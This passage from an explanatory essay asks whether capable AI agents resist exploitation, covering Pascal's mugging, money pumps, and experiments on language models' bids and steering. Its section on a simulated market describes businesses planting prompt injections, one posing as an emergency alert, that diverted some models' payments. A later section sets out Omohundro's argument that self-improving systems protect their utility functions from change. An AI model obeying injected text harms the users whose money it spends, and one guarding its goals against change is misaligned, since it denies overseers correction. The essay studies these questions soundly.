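A model gave the two bids in answer to separate questions, so it might not make the exchange if offered it. Seeing two things side by side can change a model's answers a good deal. Marks and Vollberg also asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel. Models that rated each sum in a separate conversation gave small wins almost the same ratings as large ones. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the sums together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. As with the biases that Stanovich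 and West studied, a trader who wanted to profit from the inconsistency would do best to show the tickets one at a time.

Telling the models how much money they had had an even larger effect than shortening the game. Huang and colleagues told the models that they had either $100 or $10,000 and asked how much they would pay for one game. Thirteen of the 28 offered all or nearly all of it, or named an infinite price. A player who pays $10,000 for one game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting the money back. In another version, a model had $10,000 and could play 100 games at a fixed price. About half the models offered $100 a game, the most they could afford. At that price, they would have less than a 2 percent chance of at least breaking even.

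Huang and colleagues also repeated the questions with an extra instruction to calculate the game's expected value first. The table shows how many of the 28 models then gave the extreme answer, with the setting for variation at zero:

| Question | Extreme answer | Models giving it when asked directly | Models giving it after calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited game | An infinite price | 3 | 5 |
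| Game of at most 20 tosses | $21 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 games with $10,000 | $100 a game | 15 | 22 |
| One game with $100 or $10,000 | Everything, or an infinite price | 13 | 18 |

This is the closest thing to a direct test of Alexander's claim that intelligence lets an agent do the calculation that favors the bet. The results for the two questions about a budget support that claim. The result for the unlimited game supports another of his claims, that people can reject a bet without finding the flaw in it. Twenty-three models bid a finite sum just after working out that the game's value was infinite. They may have learned from human writing that a small number is a sensible answer to this famous puzzle.

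These results warrant caution because the money was imaginary, and a model that has to answer with one number may take "the maximum amount you're willing to pay" to mean the most it can afford. Huang and colleagues also left out models that couldn't calculate the expected value correctly, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, so their results don't show whether less able models would bid more or less. They didn't run a matched experiment with people either.

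None of these experiments tests a model on Pascal's mugging itself. A useful test would have to disguise the story, because a model may have read Bostrom's dialogue and know how people usually react to it. It would also have to let the mugger raise his promise after each refusal, to see whether any promise is large enough to change the model's answer. The bids of $10,000 suggest that a model's caution about familiar puzzles is poor evidence of how it would act if given a budget for the same gamble.

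### Resistance to manipulation

Tak and colleagues tested whether models that choose more rationally are also harder to steer. They made models act as if they felt an emotion, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. A prompt describing fear made Qwen3-4B refuse almost every gamble, however favourable, while one describing anger made it accept gambles worth less than the sure amount. The effects were stronger with reasoning switched on. Tak and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms that make a model more rational also make it more sensitive to this kind of influence.

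It is debatable whether the prompts manipulated the model or just gave it an instruction. In an example Tak and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, the model works out that it should gamble and then declines because the user wants it to show fear. This is obedience more than confusion, but a swindler could exploit obedience too, and the model's correct calculation did not stop it from obeying.

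More capable models did better against ordinary sales tricks. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, language models shopped on behalf of imaginary customers for Mexican food or building work, and other models ran the businesses. A customer's model had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. Some businesses put one of these in their descriptions:

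- false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide
- made-up reviews and claims of popularity
- warnings that nearby competitors might cause food poisoning
- text posing as an instruction to the model, telling it to choose this business (a *prompt injection*)
- a stronger prompt injection, posing as an emergency alert that the competitors were closed or under investigation

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The two smaller models also fell for false credentials and made-up reviews.

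Most of these tricks work by giving the customer's model a false belief, about an award or a competitor's kitchen, so it makes sense that better judgment of evidence helps. But capability may not help against every kind of prompt injection. Tak and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models were especially susceptible to such attacks.

In the same market, every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, and better judgment did not remove this weakness. The models chose the first proposal between 60 and 100 percent of the time and the third hardly ever. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted deception best, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A business could exploit this without lying, by replying quickly and charging more. The customer's loss depends on how much better the later offers would have been.

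Customers of most models also ended up worse off when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. In one market, their total benefit (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o lost the least even though it was so easy to deceive. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, and a longer list made some of them worse at choosing which to contact.

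A buyer that always takes the first offer is also easy to predict, and a seller who can predict a buyer may be able to exploit its decision theory. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for language models about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some questions tested competence and had answers that all decision theorists accept, while others tested attitude by asking about choices on which causal and evidential decision theorists disagree. The more competent models of that time tended to favour evidential decision theory. Agents that follow this theory refuse to buy the boxes at a dollar each but pay the sender of the termite letter. If the models acted on these attitudes, greater competence would protect them from one predictor and expose them to the other.

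## Whether an intelligent agent would repair its own decision rule

A language model that would pay the sender of the termite letter did not choose its decision rule. A more capable agent might examine its rule, see how other people profit from it and replace it. Intelligence would then protect the agent indirectly, and Alexander's claim would be false for any agent that can inspect and change itself.

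*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early argument that an intelligent agent would repair its own decision rule. It claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to represent their goals as utility functions, unless something counteracts this. Omohundro explained the reasoning most clearly in a talk on the paper, posted as a transcript titled *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility is open to exploitation, which he defined as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. Competitors look for such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can rewrite itself can search for every weakness it might have and remove it in advance, if this doesn't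 take too many resources.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* about how such an agent would look from outside. An agent is coherent in this sense if some set of credences and utilities fits all its choices. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee a wasteful inconsistency in an agent, then finding it takes little computation, so the agent or its programmers could have found it too. They could do this without knowing any theorems, for example by noticing that the agent has spent $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose and back to Berkeley.

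His other example is less obvious. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. Suppose such a person holds a ticket with the 10 percent chance and pays a penny to exchange it for one with the 9 percent chance. Two ten-sided dice, rolled one at a time, decide the outcome. If the first die comes up 9, the old ticket is certain to win and the new one has a 90 percent chance, so the person pays another penny to change back. On any other roll, both tickets are worthless. The person ends up with what the original ticket would have paid, minus a penny or two.

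Neither argument helps Pascal, because his preferences aren't circular and he already maximizes expected utility. As long as gambles have finitely many outcomes, as the mugger's does, he is the kind of agent that Omohundro expects self-improvement to produce. Self-improvement could make an agent easier to mug. The agent that cut off both tails lost half a cent to a trader who offered to stay away. If it fixed this by counting every probability, and its utilities were unbounded, it would start paying muggers.

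### Bales's three premises

The philosopher Adam Bales took the argument apart. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds three premises in it and rejects them all:

- A trader can lead an agent into a certain loss if its preferences violate any of the four standard axioms of expected utility theory.
- Highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

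The axioms are completeness (the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them), transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when A is likely enough, and prefers B to the gamble when C is likely enough.

Bales knows of no money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that pays a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of the bad outcome C, and would still pay a penny if the risk were 1 percent, 0.1 percent or any smaller amount. The agent isn't certain to lose by paying, because C might otherwise have happened. This is much like paying a mugger, and Bales sees no reason to assume that capable systems would avoid it. For example, a system built to promote well-being might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

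He doubts that an adversary could easily take advantage of such a system. If a stranger promises infinite value for £100, the system should consider whether another use of the money has a better chance of producing infinite value, and there probably is one. The system may therefore refuse to pay the stranger. But it will then spend the £100 on whatever it finds most likely to produce infinite value, however small the chance, like the descendants in Beckstead and Thomas's example who research infinite value instead of building a utopia.

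The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the argument at a different axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety cite to show that any agent not maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another it could have followed, and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives maximization from the four axioms but isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem is also about losses, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley also faults a 2007 paper by Omohundro for overlooking completeness and continuity.

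Thornley thinks an agent can do without the assumption of completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent following this policy won't accept the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, the policy never makes it act against a preference. The policy would also keep the agent that only avoids dominated options from losing a cent through swaps its rule permits.

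Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds for his purpose, which is predicting behaviour. Bales and Thornley can disagree partly because an agent that follows Thornley's policy behaves, after the first swap, as if it preferred the album to the plain egg. This could be described as a new preference, or as the old gap in its preferences combined with a policy. Either way, the agent keeps its dollar without having to rank everything in advance.

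Some researchers would prefer AI systems that violate the axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends incomplete preferences on the ground that competing goals can leave a person having to choose between options they can't compare. Non-Archimedean utilities treat some outcomes as infinitely better than others, which violates continuity. Maggie, with her aquarium, has such utilities. If designers want these properties for other reasons, not all of their work on a system will move it towards the standard theory, and non-Archimedean utilities could leave it vulnerable to muggers.

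### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

The case for the premise that capable systems avoid exploitation is that people work hard to improve them, competition weeds out the weaker ones, and AI helps develop the next generation. Bales accepts that these pressures make exploitable behaviour less likely but doubts that they eliminate it. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no member's own preferences are circular. Apparently the weakness rarely does them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh it. *AI prediction case study 5* offers human beings as another counterexample, since people seldom try to improve their rationality and some deliberately avoid doing so. People can't edit their own brains, though, so this is weak evidence about a program that can edit its code.

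The benefit of removing a weakness depends on whether anyone can and will exploit it. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and own the right goods. A trader who can't do this may still be able to lie, make threats or know more about the stock market, so an agent might protect itself better by spending its time learning finance than making its preferences consistent. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which restates the case for expecting agents to act as if they maximize expected utility, calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture.

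Bales describes a subtler obstacle to repair. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to drop or reverse one of its own preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which the present system regards as paying to make things worse. So even an agent that fully understands its circular preferences may object to each way of making them transitive.

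The agent could instead keep its preferences and adopt Thornley's policy. Starting with A, it pays a fee for C, which it likes better. It then refuses to trade C for B, because it likes B less than the A it gave up. It has to act against its preference for B over C, but it pays one fee instead of three.

Bales's objection to the last premise is that any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to turn an apple into a banana, another to turn the banana into a carrot and a third to get an apple back. It may be the victim of a money pump, or it may want a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and consider the pennies well spent. An observer can't tell which without knowing something about what the agent wants. Bales therefore thinks that predictions need evidence about a system's goals. *Math for AI safety* likewise says that a theory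 able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

A weaker claim survives. Bales expects pressure on systems to approximate expected utility maximization, especially in situations that they often meet or in which others could really exploit them. This seems reasonable, but it concerns guaranteed losses, and an agent that pays a mugger or buys a predicted box doesn't see its choice as a guaranteed loss at the time.

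### Losses that an agent wants to prevent

An agent that has paid three fees to get back what it started with ranks that result below keeping its money, so it has a reason to change something. So does the owner of a St. Petersburg ticket who paid half a unit to keep a trader away. But the ticket owner will judge any change by its present utilities, and by those it would be very bad to put a ceiling on them, because it would give up every gamble it now ranks above all finite payoffs to save half a unit. If it can bind itself, a less drastic repair is to commit to keeping its ticket whatever the result. That stops the trader, but the agent remains as willing to pay a mugger as before.

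Pascal has no such complaint about the mugging, and in Russell's dialogue he looks forward to being mugged again. Omohundro's theory predicts that he would resist a repair. According to the theory, a self-improving system will usually protect its utility function from change, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve its present ones. The same tendency that removes circular preferences would therefore preserve an unbounded utility function.

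Omohundro allows exceptions, one of which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show it to its opponents, so that they leave it alone. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this idea. Their paper gives three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI system would want to change its utility function:

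- It expects to do better after the change, as measured by its *old* utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Blackmail fits these conditions well. A system that visibly hates giving in to blackmail will receive fewer threats. The difficulty is defining blackmail so that the system will still pay a barista who withholds a coffee until she gets $3.95.

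Miller and colleagues suggest that a system might also make itself immune to Pascal's mugging. Their example is a machine that wants only paperclips and meets a stranger who threatens to eradicate them on a cosmic scale. Whether the machine's present utility function would approve is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose it expects 1,000 such strangers. Each demands resources worth 1,000 paperclips and threatens to destroy 10²⁰, and the machine thinks each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to do so. Paying them all costs a million paperclips. If the machine makes itself visibly immune, frauds can do nothing to it, but some fraction *r* of the genuine muggers may carry on regardless:

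Expected loss from immunity: 1,000 × 10⁻¹² × *r* × 10²⁰ = *r* × 10¹¹ paperclips

This is less than a million only if *r* is below one in 100,000. If the threat is against 10³⁰ paperclips, *r* must be below one in a quadrillion. The machine would have to be almost certain that no genuine mugger would ignore its immunity, and a bigger threat would require still more certainty. If its estimate of *r* were too high, it would keep paying.

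Bostrom's mugger offers a reward, so Pascal gains nothing by deterring him. Pascal values each visit at 99 units, and by his present standard he would lose that much per visit if he became immune. He would therefore refuse an operation that made him immune, even if it were free.

### Predictions already made

A causal decision theorist does want to change its rule, but only for some of the cases in which the rule costs it money. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* considers an agent that can sign a contract binding it to take only box B in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is offered the contract before the prediction, it signs, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. If it is offered the contract afterwards, it refuses, because signing can no longer affect what is in the box and would cost it $1,000.

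The same thing happens with the boxes at a dollar each, for which the seller makes her prediction on Sunday. A buyer that can rewrite itself on Saturday sees that buying will lose 25 cents on average, so it binds itself to refuse. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes on Monday, it can bind itself to box 1, box 2 or neither, and it uses the same credences about Sunday's prediction for all three. By the same arithmetic it used on Tuesday, at least one box looks worth $1.50 or more, so it binds itself to buy. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's story, the buyer paid 20 cents on Monday to avoid the offer only because it could not commit itself.

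Soares and Fallenstein worked out what rule a causal decision theorist would write for itself if it could adopt any rule. Under that rule, it would do whatever would have been best according to the causal relations at the moment of rewriting. The rewritten agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after that moment. In problems that began earlier, it still treats the prediction as fixed. Someone who predicted the agent's choices before the rewriting, and whose predictions still hold, can keep profiting from them, and the agent will see no reason to rewrite itself again.

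*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that the agent can't tell it is making a mistake because its model of the world doesn't include its own decision function. This is slightly too strong, because the agent can see the mistake in any of its choices except the one it is currently making. On Monday, for example, the buyer knows that Tuesday's purchase will lose money.

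Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent's plans can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is unlikely to be correct if, by its own standards, its followers should abandon it as soon as possible, though it may deserve credit for revealing its own flaws. Either way, an agent that rewrites its decision rule early enough escapes most predictors, and greater intelligence would help it see the need sooner.

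### Learning from experience

An agent might also improve without examining its rule, by noticing which of its habits turn out badly. Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with numerical rewards and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A simple learner that tracked its average winnings would soon stop buying boxes at a dollar each. It would also stop paying muggers after losing enough wallets without receiving any of the promised happy days.

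Pascal would learn much less from the same evidence. He gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, so a thousand different muggers who break their promises are what he predicted. They barely change his opinion of the next one, who can make up for the difference by promising a little more. In this respect, a crude learner is safer than a good reasoner, which supports Alexander. But the crude learner is safer because it ignores whatever it hasn't experienced, so it would also cancel its fire insurance after enough years without a fire.

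Experience can teach an agent only about losses that occur and that it recognizes as losses. It doesn't protect the agent from a mugger who comes once with an irresistible offer, or from Yudkowsky's stranger, whose victims live in a simulation the agent never sees. Bales notes that present methods have a similar limit. Developers optimize a system in its training environment, so it may look like an expected utility maximizer in situations similar to training but behave differently elsewhere.

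Evolution may have given people a more general defence. Rupert (2018), in *No, I won't go there, it feels like you're trying to Pascal-mug me*, suggests that the mugger's reasoning feels suspicious because people who were regularly persuaded by such arguments would be easy for others to exploit. An AI system could have a similar alarm that made it spend more time computing before it acted on an argument with this pattern. The suggestion might explain how people dismiss Pascal's Wager without finding the flaw, although Rupert offers it only as a plausible guess. The repair is incomplete because more computing time would help against an argument with a hidden mistake, but repeating Pascal's calculation gives the same result. The alarm would have to overrule the calculation, and a maximizer that trusts its calculation has no reason to install such an alarm.

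### Weaknesses that last

Casper hypothesized that a very capable system could keep a flawed rule indefinitely if the flaw rarely did harm. This conflicts with Omohundro's view, because he expects a self-improving system to look for weaknesses that nobody has used yet. Yudkowsky's argument is more compatible with Casper's hypothesis. He grants that the process that builds a system might overlook some inconsistency, although the system would also have to leave it in place when it later improved itself.

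Causal decision theory is a doubtful example of a lasting weakness. Casper observes that a causal decision theorist would overwrite its code before facing Newcomb's predictor and would regret its rule afterwards, even though it takes both boxes at the time. If the agent can modify itself and foresees such predictors, most of the weakness will disappear. Willingness to pay in Pascal's mugging looks more durable, because the agent approves of paying before, during and after the mugging. But Casper counts a rule as failing only if a utility maximizer would want to commit itself in advance to a different one. Pascal wouldn't want to, so paying the mugger is not a failure by this standard.

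According to Casper, the hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build AI systems at or above the human level with obvious failures of this kind. This is hard to establish because, under the hypothesis, the weakness seldom appears in ordinary use, so an excellent record there would be little evidence against it. A single capable system with a lasting weakness would support the hypothesis. Testers would have to look for the weakness deliberately, with offers and predictions that the system would rarely meet otherwise, and check again after the system had been free to revise itself.
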